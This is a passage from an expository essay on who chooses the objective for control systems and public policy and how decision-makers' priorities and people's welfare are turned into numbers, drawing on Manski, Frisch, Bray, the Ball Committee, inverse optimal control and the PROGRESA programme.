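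Some people care how income is distributed, or whether everyone has the same opportunities, even when their own income is unaffected. Others want to increase certain inequalities, or favour discrimination against some group. Manski points out that a welfare function built from people's preferences could include all of these. An authority may well be right to remove the hostile preferences, but in doing so it relies on its own view of which preferences deserve respect.

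People may also have preferences about how their preferences are combined. One fisher may think the board should add up everyone's gains and losses, while another may think it should protect whoever would lose most. Economists usually make this choice for them. Manski describes it as a "meta-decision" that welfare economics assigns to an imagined planner outside society.

### When participants help to shape the objective

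Giving people some influence over the objective has a cost, and Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, worked out how large it can be. In their standard case, a designer divides goods among a number of people. Each person reports how much each good is worth to them, and the designer maximises the total. In the participatory version, people also report how much they dislike inequality, and each person's score becomes

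v = u − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

Here u is the person's utility from their own goods, α is their dislike of being behind and β is their dislike of being ahead. Both averages include everyone else, and anyone who isn't ahead (or behind) contributes zero. The designer then maximises total v instead of total u. Shirali and colleagues define the loss as the resulting fall in total u, and the gain as the rise in total v.

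Suppose two farmers, C and D, share 90 hours of water from a canal. An hour is worth £5 to C and somewhat less to D, and both farmers have α and β of 0.2. The standard designer gives C all 90 hours, worth £450. In the participatory version, each pound of inequality takes 40p off the total score, 20p because C dislikes being ahead and 20p because D dislikes being behind, so the standard division scores £270. The best participatory division depends on what an hour is worth to D.

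| Value of an hour to D | Hours for C and D | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4.90 | 44.5 and 45.5 | £5 | £175 |
| £4.00 | 40 and 50 | £50 | £130 |
| £2.20 | 27.5 and 62.5 | £175 | £5 |
| £2.00 | 90 and 0 | £0 | £0 |

When water is worth nearly as much to D as to C, sharing it loses almost nothing by the standard measure and gains a great deal by the farmers' own. The comparison reverses when an hour of water is worth £2.20 to D. At £2, moving an hour from C to D would cut the total by £3 and narrow the gap by £7. Each pound of narrowing counts for 40p, so the gain is worth only £2.80 and the water stays with C.

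Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss, as a share of total utility, grows at most in proportion to the dislike of inequality, and that this limit does not rise with the number of people. Under some stricter kinds of fairness, such as guaranteeing everyone at least a proportional share, the possible loss does rise as more people are added. The loss is largest when everyone wants the same goods but some get much less utility from them, and it shrinks when people want different things. The ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit, as the first row of the table suggests. If an hour were worth £4.99 to D, the loss would be about 45p and the gain about £180.

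These results are encouraging for participation, but the gain can never be negative, because the designer maximises the same total that is used to measure it. The gain is an improvement only if v represents what people want, and D has a reason to misreport. In the last row, D could claim an α of 0.3 instead of 0.2 and receive about 64 hours of water, worth £129. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to get honest answers.

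Individuals can also end up worse off. When an hour is worth £4 to D, farmer C falls from £450 to £200, and Shirali and colleagues construct cases with n people in which one person keeps little more than 1/n of their former utility. The designer also retains considerable authority, because they chose which objectives people can express a view on and decided to add people's scores together.

### Experts

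Experts can usually predict the effects of a decision better than anyone else. They can also speak for people who cannot take part, as a fisheries biologist might for those who will fish a river in fifty years. They may also be more consistent, because a formula gives the same answer every time. But knowing what a policy will do does not make someone an authority on whether the result is good, and experts who choose the objective can hide a disagreement about values inside a technical number.

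Manski cites two 2007 studies of climate policy. Nicholas Stern used a low discount rate and concluded that the world should cut emissions quickly, while William Nordhaus used a higher rate and concluded that it should cut them slowly. The rate partly expresses how much future generations' interests should count, and the researchers choose it in this kind of study.

Another case comes from medicine, where an expert group recommended in 2021 removing race from the formulas that doctors use to assess kidney disease, and major medical centres did so. Supporters of such changes argue that race stands in for social conditions and that using it can perpetuate unequal care. Manski replies that leaving out a useful predictor makes care less accurate, and that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities. People on either side could agree that someone should have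 studied what patients would accept.

*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation increasingly leaves control engineers to assume what society wants, and that in practice "industry norms and conventions" largely drive their choices. The paper considers households that sell solar power to a local grid. On a bright day the wires cannot carry all the power, so the operator has to limit the output of some panels. The operator could waste as little energy as possible, but that might mean cutting one household's output heavily because of its place on the line. It could instead make the largest cut as small as possible, or use a formula that never cuts anyone off entirely. Laws and policies support each of these rules, since they call for more renewable power, equal access to the grid and safe conditions for investment.

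Hall and colleagues want engineers to state which comparisons between people a design relies on, and to publish the resulting formula with its weights. A household could then see why its panels had been curtailed. But they aim to help engineers fulfil a "societal mandate", and Manski's doubts about the general welfare apply to that mandate too. If the law supports three different rules, the engineer still chooses between them, even if they report the choice openly.

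In his Lindau lecture, Frisch tried to limit the experts' authority through the choice of variables. He wanted the preference function to consist mainly of things ordinary people can make up their minds about without expert knowledge, such as unemployment. He would leave out the trade balance, because its importance lies in its effects on other things, unless omitting it made the analysis too complicated. This seems a good rule for most public systems. For example, a fisher can say how bad it would be to lose the spring catch, but probably not what weight to put on dissolved oxygen.

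Even so, Frisch's experts would have had considerable influence over what the politicians ended up wanting, because the experts would have calculated what was possible. They were to work out the best policy under a party's stated preferences, show it to the politicians, adjust the preference function if the politicians disliked the result, and repeat. Sometimes they would have had to persuade the politicians to settle for something other than what they wanted.

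### A fair procedure

People who disagree about the right objective may still agree on a fair way to choose one. A farmer who loses a vote on the river has more reason to accept the result than one overruled by a hydrologist, because the farmer's vote counted equally and there will be another vote. Research that Hall and colleagues cite has found that acceptance depends on how a decision is reached as well as on who gets what. A deliberating assembly, such as a group of citizens chosen by lot, also gives its members time to hear evidence and the people affected by the decision. They may change their minds, which a survey of existing preferences does not allow for.

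Broadly, Frisch wanted the parties in parliament to state their own preference functions first and then negotiate a compromise. He thought parliament should spend most of its time debating this compromise and its consequences. He called the usual practice of deciding measures one by one "prehistoric".

When a parliament votes on measures separately, it can produce results that nobody wants. Suppose three parties of equal size vote on three projects. Each project benefits the supporters of two parties by £1 million each and costs the supporters of the third £3 million, and a different party loses each time. Every project passes by two votes to one. Each party's supporters gain £1 million twice and lose £3 million once, which leaves them £1 million worse off than if parliament had rejected all three projects. A vote on a compromise function that ranked the overall results would avoid this,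 provided the function respected the Pareto principle.

Procedures for choosing the objective also have weaknesses. A simple vote ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose, so two people who mildly prefer a warm room can outvote one person who gets ill from the heat. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Somebody must also decide who may vote, which options go on the ballot and how large a majority is needed. People could vote on these rules too, but somebody would have to set the rules for that vote.

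### Who chooses the rule for choosing

Every answer so far leads to this regress in some form. If people disagree about how to combine their preferences, an economist could survey their preferences about that too, but would then need a way to combine the survey's results. Manski concludes that welfare economics can't be based entirely on people's own preferences. At some level a planner has to specify a second welfare function to settle disagreements about the first.

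Referring the choice to a higher authority may not help. In the irrigation example, a board that adds up all three groups' gains and losses picks the 40 per cent plan, which has a net gain of £50,000 against £35,000 for the 20 per cent plan. If the board instead looks only at the group that does worst, it picks the 20 per cent plan, because the largest loss is £5,000 rather than £15,000.

Suppose the three groups care only about results, and the board asks which of these two rules it should use. If it compares the rules by adding up the results across groups, it will choose adding up, because that gives the larger total. If it compares them by how the worst-off group does, it will choose the worst-off rule, because that gives the smaller loss. The same thing would happen if the board asked which rule it should use to make that comparison.

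Philosophers and economists have tried to stop the regress by finding a rule that everyone would accept. John Harsanyi in 1955 and John Rawls in 1971 both asked what rational people would choose if they did not know who in society they would turn out to be. People who did not know whether they would be farmers, for example, could not favour a rule because it suited their own group. This is the most ambitious reply to the regress, because unanimous agreement would need no further rule to interpret it.

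Harsanyi argued that such people would treat every position as equally likely and maximise their average utility, which amounts to maximising the sum of everyone's utilities. Rawls argued that they would protect the worst-off position. If each group on the river is treated as one person and pounds stand in for utility, Harsanyi's reasoning favours the 40 per cent plan (an average of about £16,700 against £11,700), while a rule like Rawls's favours the 20 per cent plan. Rawls meant his principle for society's basic institutions, not for decisions like this one, but he and Harsanyi reached different rules from much the same thought experiment. Manski quotes Arrow's conclusion that "there cannot be any rule that is completely acceptable to all."

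A more modest reply is that people can still make a decision, even if the regress may keep them from fully justifying it. Two children who can't agree whose turn it is may toss a coin without first voting on whether to use one. Frisch takes the deciding body to be whichever one the country's political system produces. This stops the regress at existing institutions, including those of the junta, whose subjects may obey out of fear. The reply is more convincing where the people affected can challenge and change the procedure without being punished, as when a constitution contains rules for its own amendment.

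The board can also sometimes leave the disagreement about rules unresolved. Neither adding up nor protecting whoever does worst selects the plan to divert 60 per cent of the river or the plan to divert 80 per cent, so people who accept either rule can reject both plans now and argue later about whether to divert 20 or 40 per cent.

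## Turning decision-makers' priorities into numbers

Once it is clear who decides, the controller needs that authority's priorities as numbers. A finance minister may want both faster growth and lower unemployment but be unable to say how much of one to give up for the other. An analyst can ask the minister or infer the answer from the minister's past decisions.

Economists have applied optimal control to whole national economies. An analyst combines a model of the economy with an objective function, and a computer searches for the path of taxes, spending or interest rates that scores best. By 1976, researchers had applied control theory to about fifty models (Kendrick, 1976, *Applications of Control Theory to Macroeconomics*). Objectives were harder to supply than models, and Pierce (1974), in *Quantitative Analysis for Decisions at the Federal Reserve*, listed specifying them among the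 problems the US central bank had met in using these methods.

### Frisch's interview

Ragnar Frisch, who wanted governments to write down their preference functions, devised an interview method for measuring them. He told the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings that he had developed it partly through conversations with senior politicians, including Nehru of India and Nasser of Egypt. The expert first makes a rough guess at the function from general knowledge of the party or government, then uses the interview to improve it before computing any policy.

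For each variable, the expert chooses a better and a worse value, far enough apart to matter but close enough to imagine. The expert then offers the politician pairs of packages with different values of the same two variables, and the politician answers "left", "right" or "indifferent". Frisch wanted politicians to choose as if Santa Claus were offering the packages, without asking what policies would produce them. If a minister considers how unemployment could be cut to 4 per cent, the answer no longer reflects preferences alone.

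Suppose growth ranges from 2 to 6 per cent and unemployment from 4 to 8 per cent. In the first question, each package has the better value of one variable and the worse value of the other. After that, the expert changes only one of the four numbers.

| Question | Left: growth, unemployment | Right: growth, unemployment | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **6%**, 8% | 2%, 4% | Left |
| 2 | **2%**, 8% | 2%, 4% | Right |
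| 3 | **4%**, 8% | 2%, 4% | Left |
| 4 | **3%**, 8% | 2%, 4% | Right |
| 5 | **3.5%**, 8% | 2%, 4% | Indifferent |

The minister prefers the left package at first, so the expert cuts its growth to 2 per cent. The second answer is obvious, since the right package now has the same growth and less unemployment, but the expert now has one growth value that is too high for indifference and one that is too low. In the third question, the expert tries the value halfway between them, and each later question halves the remaining interval. Frisch noticed that people take longer to answer as they get close to indifference, and suggested that an expert could use a stopwatch to guess the final value.

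The minister finds growth of 3.5 per cent with 8 per cent unemployment as good as growth of 2 per cent with 4 per cent unemployment. So 1.5 points of growth offset 4 points of unemployment, or 0.375 points of growth for each point of unemployment. If that rate is the same throughout the range, the preference function is

P = growth − 0.375 × unemployment

and both packages score 0.5.

Five variables make ten pairs, but the expert needs only four runs, one for each of four pairs that together connect all five variables. The other rates can be worked out from these. For example, the rate at which the minister trades unemployment against growth and the rate for growth against inflation together imply a rate for unemployment against inflation. There are 125 ways to choose the four pairs. Any further run tests whether the minister's answers are consistent.

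Frisch tried this in October 1970 with a senior civil servant in Norway's finance ministry. The official listed 17 things worth discussing, and they used the first five: unemployment, growth, regional differences in income, consumer prices and the trade balance. Two of the runs implied a rate of about 0.72 between unemployment and regional differences, while a direct comparison gave 0.675. Frisch thought this agreement was fairly good for so few questions.

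Another result looked absurd because the official seemed willing to give up a whole percentage point of growth to improve the trade balance by only 123 million kroner. Frisch explained that the comparison had ended at a very large trade deficit, which had frightened the official. The rate was therefore reasonable near that deficit but not elsewhere. The interview covered trade deficits from 3 to 11 billion kroner, and if the rate applied across that whole range, cutting the deficit from the highest to the lowest would be worth 65 percentage points of growth.

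Showing politicians the computed policy, as Frisch planned, can catch mistakes like this. Suppose that, in the model, the economy can achieve three combinations of growth and unemployment.

| Plan | Growth | Unemployment | Score at 0.375 | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 7% | **1.375** | −0.2 |
| B | 3% | 5% | 1.125 | **0** |
| C | 1.5% | 4% | 0 | −0.9 |

Plan A scores highest on the function from the interview, but the minister looks at its 7 per cent unemployment and says that B would be better. To prefer B, the minister must value avoiding 2 points of unemployment more than 1 point of growth, so the rate must be above 0.5 points of growth per point of unemployment. The expert raises it to 0.6, and B then scores highest.

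But with a rate of 0.6, the minister should not have been indifferent in the fifth question. Perhaps extra growth matters less to the minister once growth reaches 3 per cent, which a constant rate cannot express. The minister may also have answered carelessly, or changed their mind on seeing the plan. The expert's influence need not be bad, since people often learn what they want by seeing what they would get. But because of that influence, the minister needs to understand the process, and Frisch took this too lightly when he suggested that experts might get the information without the politicians noticing.

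### Bray's priorities

Jeremy Bray, a Labour politician who also worked on economic models, proposed a quicker kind of question in *Predictive Control of a Stochastic Model of the U.K. Economy* (1974). He argued that politicians could not pick the best of all possible paths for the economy, because nobody could set out all the paths for them, but they could say how much they wanted a little more of something. He would tell a politician that consumer spending had risen by 7 per cent last year, public spending by 3.5 per cent and prices by 6 per cent. He would then ask what priority, from 0 to 10, the politician gave to a further 1 per cent of each kind of spending, and to 1 per cent less inflation. Finally, he would repeat the question supposing the rates had been 3, 7 and 2 per cent.

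Suppose a minister gives lower inflation a priority of 9 when inflation is 6 per cent, and of 1 when it is 2 per cent. A straight line through these answers reaches zero at 1.5 per cent, which becomes the target. The same minister gives consumer spending a priority of 3 when it is growing by 7 per cent, and of 7 when it is growing by 3 per cent. That line reaches zero at 10 per cent. Bray's function adds up a squared term for each variable. Apart from a constant factor, it is

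C = −½ [a₁(x₁ − g₁)² + a₂(x₂ − g₂)² + …]

Here x is the value of a variable, g is its target, and a is how quickly its priority rises with distance from the target (in the example, 2 for inflation and 1 for consumer spending). The priority is the partial derivative of C, the rate at which the score changes when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. For inflation, Bray would reverse the sign because the minister wants less of it.

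In the first situation, reducing inflation has three times the priority of raising consumer spending. In the second, raising consumer spending has seven times the priority of reducing inflation. A single function can therefore represent priorities that change with circumstances.

The drawback of Bray's method is that it relies on the ratios between the scores people give. Frisch needed to know only which package was better, whereas Bray needed a 9 for inflation to mean three times as much as a 3 for consumer spending. A minister who says 9 to mean "very important" may have no such ratio in mind. Because the function squares deviations from the target, it also rates 12 per cent growth in consumer spending no better than 8 per cent when the target is 10 per cent.

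Bray sketched one set of priorities for a possible Labour government and another for a possible Conservative one, as illustrations rather than from interviews with either party. The variables included unemployment, prices, real wages, consumption, public spending and profits. He wanted researchers to run the same economic model with different priorities to see how much the choice affected the economy. If it made little difference, the parties could stop arguing about some of the weights.

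He thought Britain was a good place to try optimal control because its government had a majority in Parliament and could instruct the central bank. But he saw limits that better interviews would not remove. British governments almost never adopted policies that their forecasters expected to miss the target path by more than 0.5 per cent of GDP in the year ahead, while the standard error of his own model's forecast was 1.75 per cent. He also doubted that control by one authority was necessarily best, since several authorities might do better when information is late and unreliable.

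### The Ball Committee

The British Treasury proposed an advisory committee on policy optimisation in October 1975, according to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament. Hansard's *Committee on Policy Optimisation* records that the committee was to consider how far optimal control had developed and whether using it would be feasible and valuable for the Treasury. R. J. Ball of the London Business School chaired the committee from 1976, and its members included the economists James Mirrlees and Denis Sargan and officials from the Treasury and the Bank of England.

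The committee published its report in April 1978. In the Commons the next month, the MP Terence Higgins said he saw no reason why Treasury ministers should not state their objectives explicitly and consistently, which would provide the "criterion function" that the report discussed (Hansard, 1978). Joel Barnett, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, promised to bear his remarks in mind.

The Treasury responded mainly by strengthening its research. According to Hansard, it planned to appoint three economists to work mainly on research, make more use of academic consultants, and give its academic advisory panel an independent chairman and a wider role. Optimisation methods would "continue to be studied", but none of the main changes required ministers to write down what they wanted.

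Ten years later, the Bank of England discussion paper *Optimal control of stochastic non-linear models* (Hall, Harnett and Stephenson, 1988) associated three objections with the Ball report. Economists were unsure which model of the economy was right. They had trouble identifying a suitable objective function. And people change their behaviour when they expect policy to change, which makes policy harder to plan.

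Hall, Harnett and Stephenson thought that uncertainty about the model was the main remaining obstacle. They saw less obvious progress on objective functions than on people's expectations, where research had grown enormously, but they thought further progress on objective functions required experience more than new theory. This seems too optimistic, because analysts can learn from experience which objectives produce absurd policies, but not how much unemployment a minister should accept for lower inflation. Their own demonstration required no such trade-off because it had only one target, which was to keep the current account of the balance of payments close to zero using government spending.

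### One survey, four sets of weights

A more recent attempt in Slovenia shows how much an analyst can add when turning survey answers into an objective. For *How Can the Preferences of Policy Makers Be Operationalised in Optimum Control* (2024), Blueschke, Weyerstrass and colleagues sent 14 questionnaires in summer 2017, six to budget experts at the finance ministry and eight to the groups in parliament. They received eight replies. Respondents gave 10 points to the most important of eight economic indicators and fewer to the others. GDP growth had the highest average score (9.5), followed by public debt (8.8) and the trade balance (8.6), while inflation came last (6.9).

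The researchers put these aims into an objective function that penalises squared departures from "ideal" paths. They added three measures of output that the survey had not covered, and penalties for moving the government's instruments, such as the VAT rate and public investment, away from their own ideal paths. They then calculated the best policy for 2018 to 2030 under each of four sets of weights, and compared the policies by measuring their losses with equal weights.

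| Weights on the targets | Loss on targets | Loss on instruments | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everything | 87.0 | 54.7 | 141.7 |
| 2 for the surveyed aims, 1 for the additions | 77.4 | 67.4 | 144.8 |
| Average marks, 1 for the additions | 56.2 | 144.8 | 201.1 |
| Ranks from 9 down to 2, 1 for the additions | 67.8 | 107.7 | 175.4 |

(The published list of weights for the second row does not quite match this description, since it gives GDP growth and inflation a weight of 1.)

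The economy followed broadly similar paths under all four sets of weights, but the government had to use its policy instruments to very different extents. Compared with equal weights, using the average marks as weights cut the loss on targets by about a third but made the loss on instruments more than two and a half times as large. The total loss in the last column is calculated with equal weights, so the equal-weights policy necessarily has the lowest total, and the column cannot show which policy is best.

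Using the average marks as weights produced the most active policy, largely because the marks were large numbers. The weight on a typical aim rose from 1 to more than 8, and Blueschke and colleagues do not report a matching increase in the weights on the instruments. If respondents had given marks out of 100, using those as weights would have made the policy more active still, even with the same opinions. The survey did not cover how much respondents minded large changes in taxes or spending. Blueschke and colleagues preferred the weights based on ranks as a compromise between following the answers and avoiding too much intervention, but deciding how much is too much is a political judgement.

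The questions were also less directly about trade-offs than Frisch's. They asked how important each indicator was for judging the condition of the economy. A doctor may consider temperature very important for judging a patient's condition without wanting to sacrifice much to lower it by half a degree. Because the marks came from officials and from parties inside and outside the government, their average may not match the priorities of any body with the power to decide.

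Priorities can also go out of date. Neck (2026), one of the researchers, still presented the 2017 marks and the four sets of weights in slides from March 2026. Blueschke and colleagues would like to show policymakers the calculated results and ask for their priorities again, as Frisch recommended, but say this would need a much larger project.

### Inferring weights from past decisions

Frisch accepted that people do not always act as they say they would in an interview. An analyst can instead look at what they chose and work out which weights would make that choice the best one available.

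Suppose the irrigation authority in the earlier example diverts 80 per cent of the river every summer when it could divert 60 per cent. The higher share gives farmers an extra £10,000 a year and costs the town and fishery an extra £40,000 in total. If the board knew this and chose the plan it thought best, it must have valued each pound lost downstream at less than 25p of farmers' income. Comparisons with the other two plans give looser limits, so the board's choice fits any weight from zero up to 25p. Only further choices in other conditions could narrow this range.

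The estimate also depends on what the board knew. If it did not know about the damage to the fishery, it was weighing the farmers' £10,000 against an extra £25,000 for the town alone, and the limit rises to 40p. An analyst who assumes the board knew about the damage will wrongly conclude that the board was indifferent to it.

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to central banks. In *The Policy Preferences of the US Federal Reserve*, Dennis (2004) assumed that the Federal Reserve had set policy optimally, and estimated its objective function together with the economic relationships that constrained it. The implicit inflation target was about 1.4 per cent for the period after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. This estimate is useful if policy was close to optimal, but if the Federal Reserve often misjudged the economy, the estimated preferences may partly reflect its mistakes.

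### Who benefits most and who counts most

An authority may put a group first because it values that group's welfare more, or because the group gains more from the same help. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) developed a way to separate the two. Suppose a programme ranks household E ahead of household F. If E would gain 30 from the programme and F would gain 10, the ranking makes sense as long as E's welfare weight is more than a third of F's, so E could come first even if the authority values its welfare less. If the gains were the other way round, E's weight would have to be more than three times F's.

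In their model, the value of helping a household is

welfare weight × (value of the effects on the household + a fixed value of helping)

The effects may include several outcomes, such as health and schooling, each with its own weight. The researchers first estimate how much each household would gain. They then look for the welfare weights and outcome weights that best explain the order in which the policy ranks households, allowing for random error.

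Björkegren and colleagues applied this method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997. Its administrators randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998, while the rest waited until 2000. Comparing the two groups shows the payments' effects and how they differed between kinds of household. The researchers used these differences to interpret the poverty score by which the programme ranked 7,767 households. They also estimated the weights implied by a revised score from 2003, and surveyed Mexican residents in 2023 about whom such a programme should favour.

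| Household characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied welfare weight, 1999 | Implied welfare weight, 2003 | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Higher income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each extra member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

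The figures are on a logarithmic scale, where zero means the characteristic makes no difference and a negative number means lower priority or weight. Indigenous households ranked much higher than otherwise similar households in 1999. But they also gained much more from the money, and after adjusting for this, the implied weight on their welfare was about a sixth lower than for those similar households. A policy that weighted all households equally would have put indigenous households even further ahead.

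This negative weight is less certain than its narrow confidence interval (−0.225 to −0.042) suggests. It became positive when the researchers used only each household's eligibility instead of the full ranking, and also when they valued every extra peso of consumption equally. The more reliable finding is that the ranking alone greatly exaggerates how much the programme favoured indigenous households for their own sake.

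The weights on outcomes are also surprising. PROGRESA's documents stressed children's health and education, yet effects on health and schooling account for less than 1 per cent of the programme's estimated value. About 55 per cent comes from providing the money at all and about 45 per cent from higher consumption. Parents choose how to spend the money, so the weight on each of these outcomes measures how far the valuation implied by the policy differs from the parents' own. The government may therefore still have valued children's health despite the small shares. The estimates for health and schooling are also imprecise.

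The method can separate benefits from weights only if some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not the weight it receives in the policy. Björkegren and colleagues used fine details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. The estimates would be wrong if the designers cared about those details for their own sake. The designers may also have expected different effects from those the trial found. They built the score to predict which households had low incomes, so the estimated values would justify the ranking, but perhaps nobody held them or chose a weight for indigenous households.

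Putting priorities into numbers can help people choose better values. Björkegren and colleagues calculated that a version of the programme designed only to improve school attendance would favour richer households, and would cut missed school days from 0.169 to 0.146 per child a month. An official who dislikes that ranking has a reason to reconsider the objective before anyone adopts it.

### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

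Kalman (1964) studied a purer version of the problem in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* He started with a control law, the rule that turns measurements into actions, and asked which objectives would make it optimal. This is the inverse problem of optimal control. Kalman solved it for systems that have a single control, respond in proportion to their inputs, and follow rules that stay the same over time, with objectives that are sums of squared terms.

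Kalman found that a stable rule is optimal for some objective of this kind only if, roughly, its feedback does not worsen the effect of disturbances at any frequency, from slow drifts to rapid vibrations. Some rules fail this condition, so they do not optimise any objective of this kind.

The test doesn't work if the class of objectives is too wide. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that when the objective may include a product of the system's state and the control, every linear system whose feedback depends only on its current state is optimal for some objective, so being optimal for some objective is no evidence that a controller is good.

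A reservoir can show why this matters in practice. Suppose the water is x centimetres above its target, and each day the operator releases enough to lower it by u centimetres. The operator always releases half the excess, so u = x/2. Two possible cost functions are

(x − u)² + u²

3(x − u)² + u² + 2xu

The first weights missing the target and releasing water equally. The second gives three times as much weight to missing the target, but adds a penalty for releasing water when the reservoir is already high, perhaps because the river below is then high too. Both are lowest when u is half of x, so if the operator follows this rule, no one can tell from the records which of the two applies, even with years of data.

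Suppose the reservoir is at its target and rain is reliably forecast to raise it by 8 centimetres. The remaining excess will be 8 − u, and the term 2xu is zero because x is zero. The optimal release is 4 centimetres under the first function and 6 under the second. An engineer who used the old records to automate the reservoir would have to choose between the functions, and might do so without realising it. Asking the operator about the forecast would quickly settle which to use, which is a good reason to combine the two approaches.

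Even if past decisions implied a single weight, it would describe only what the operator had been doing. The irrigation board may have diverted 80 per cent of the river because the farmers had a majority, or because nobody had measured the damage to the fishery. An automatic gate that used the inferred weight would keep the same policy after the majority changed or the damage was measured. A better use of the estimate is to tell the board that it has been counting each pound lost downstream as less than 25p, and ask whether it wants to continue.

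## Measuring what each affected person wants

The irrigation table gave the fishery's loss in pounds without establishing how much a poor spawning season harms the people who fish there. That harm is harder to measure than a river's flow, because people disagree about what counts as a loss as well as about its size.

Suppose a council is considering a noise barrier beside a motorway. It could ask residents whether they want the barrier, work out what they would want if they understood the acoustics, estimate how much they would pay for it, or check whether people in quieter streets are more satisfied with their lives. An objective function could use any of these measures to represent a resident's interest, and the results may differ for the same resident.

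Part of the difficulty is philosophical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of what is good for a person into three kinds. Roughly, hedonist theories count only pleasure and pain, desire theories count whether people get what they want, and objective-list theories count some things, such as friendship or health, as good for people whether or not they want them. If a resident wants the street to be quiet after they have moved away, the barrier benefits them on some desire theories but not on a hedonist one, since they will never hear the difference.

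Economists mostly use preferences to measure what people want. Harsanyi, who argued for adding up utilities, defended this choice against hedonism in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He said that when he gave a friend a present, his main purpose was to please the friend, not himself, so people evidently want things other than their own pleasure. He also held that a person's own wants have to be the final test of what is good for them, a principle he called preference autonomy.

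### What people choose, and what they would choose if they knew more

The simplest approach is to take people's preferences as they are and infer them from choices, including choices between gambles. Harsanyi described a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, but winning must matter to him about a thousand times as much as losing $5, perhaps because he needs the money for a deposit on a car.

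Critics such as Rawls objected that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that people take risks for things that are important to them, so the risks are evidence of how important those things are. This is reasonable if people understand the gamble. But someone who buys a lottery ticket may want the prize less than the purchase suggests, because they overestimate the chance of winning or because they enjoy lotteries.

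Harsanyi dealt with mistakes by distinguishing manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences. A person's true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. Suppose a resident opposes the barrier because they wrongly believe it will reflect noise into their bedroom. Their manifest preference is against the barrier, but their true preference may well be for it.

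Nobody can observe a true preference. The council can get closer to residents' true preferences by playing them recordings from a similar site, answering their questions and asking them again a month later. This is safer than having an engineer predict what they would say, because the residents still give the answer. But no briefing contains all the facts, and two honest briefings might lead people to different conclusions. Harsanyi accepted that analysts often lack reliable information about manifest preferences and are even less likely to have it about true ones.

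### Willingness to pay

A person's willingness to pay is the most money they would give up to get something. Cost-benefit analysts like it because it puts quiet, views and journey times in the same unit as construction costs. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on judging public spending, tells officials to start from market prices, but quiet has no market price.

Analysts can instead infer what people want from what they already do. They can compare the prices of similar houses on noisy and quiet streets, a method called hedonic pricing. For a park with free entry, they can add up the time and money that visitors spend on getting there. These methods rely on real sacrifices, but they can mislead. Quiet streets may also have better schools, and the people who mind noise most may have moved away before anyone studied the area. Travel costs also leave out people who never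 visit a fishery but want it to survive.

Analysts can also survey people about what they would pay, even for a barrier that does not exist yet, but respondents do not actually have to pay. The UK government warns that their answers are often biased or inconsistent, and tells officials to use such surveys only when they lack robust evidence from behaviour.

Even an accurate figure for what a person would pay depends on what they can afford. Suppose someone earning £100,000 a year would pay £100 for a barrier, and someone earning £20,000 would pay £30 for the same barrier. Measured in pounds, the richer person's gain is more than three times as large.

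Now suppose that utility is the logarithm of income. The utility of one more pound is then proportional to 1 divided by income, so it is five times as great for the poorer person. The richer person's £100 gain is therefore equivalent to only £20 for the poorer person. This is less than the poorer person's £30 gain, so the ranking of the two gains reverses.

| | Earns £100,000 | Earns £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
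| Would pay for the barrier | **£100** | £30 |
| Payment as a share of income | 0.10% | **0.15%** |
| Gain in the poorer person's pounds, if utility is logarithmic | £20 | **£30** |
| The same, using the UK government's estimate | £12 | **£30** |

The logarithm is an estimate of how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer, and evidence can show that it is wrong. The UK government uses a slightly steeper fall, taken from a review of international evidence. Its formula raises the ratio of incomes to the power of 1.3, where the logarithm implies a power of 1, so a pound is worth about eight times as much to the poorer person. The government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting acknowledges that the evidence supports a range of powers, but in this example the poorer person's gain is larger for any power above about 0.75.

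The value judgement is that equal gains in utility should count equally, whoever receives them. The calculation also assumes that the two people would get the same utility from the same income. This cannot be established from their choices alone, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. An analyst who adds up pounds without adjusting them also makes a value judgement. If the logarithm is right, the unadjusted sum counts a unit of the richer person's utility five times as much as a unit of the poorer person's.

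The unit in which analysts measure people's gains can determine much of how a government should judge policies, as Eden (2020) proves in *Aggregating Welfare Gains*. Macroeconomists often measure a person's gain from a policy as the percentage increase in everything they consume that would be just as good for them. Eden considers a government that respects the Pareto principle, treats people anonymously, and judges policies only by their objective effects and these percentages. If people's tastes do not change in a certain way as they get richer, this government must approve a policy exactly when the sum of ln(1 + gain) across people is positive.

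If both people spend all their income, a scheme that gives the richer one £100 and costs the poorer one £30 fails this test, although together they are £70 better off. The rule doesn't require measuring utility. But somebody still has to choose percentages over pounds, and Eden leaves open which measure is right.

### Life satisfaction

In life-satisfaction surveys, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. Analysts then estimate how things like noise or unemployment affect the ratings when other circumstances are the same. This method doesn't depend on what people can afford to pay, and respondents don't have to guess how much a barrier would change their lives. These studies have found, for example, that unemployment lowers satisfaction by more than the loss of income can explain.

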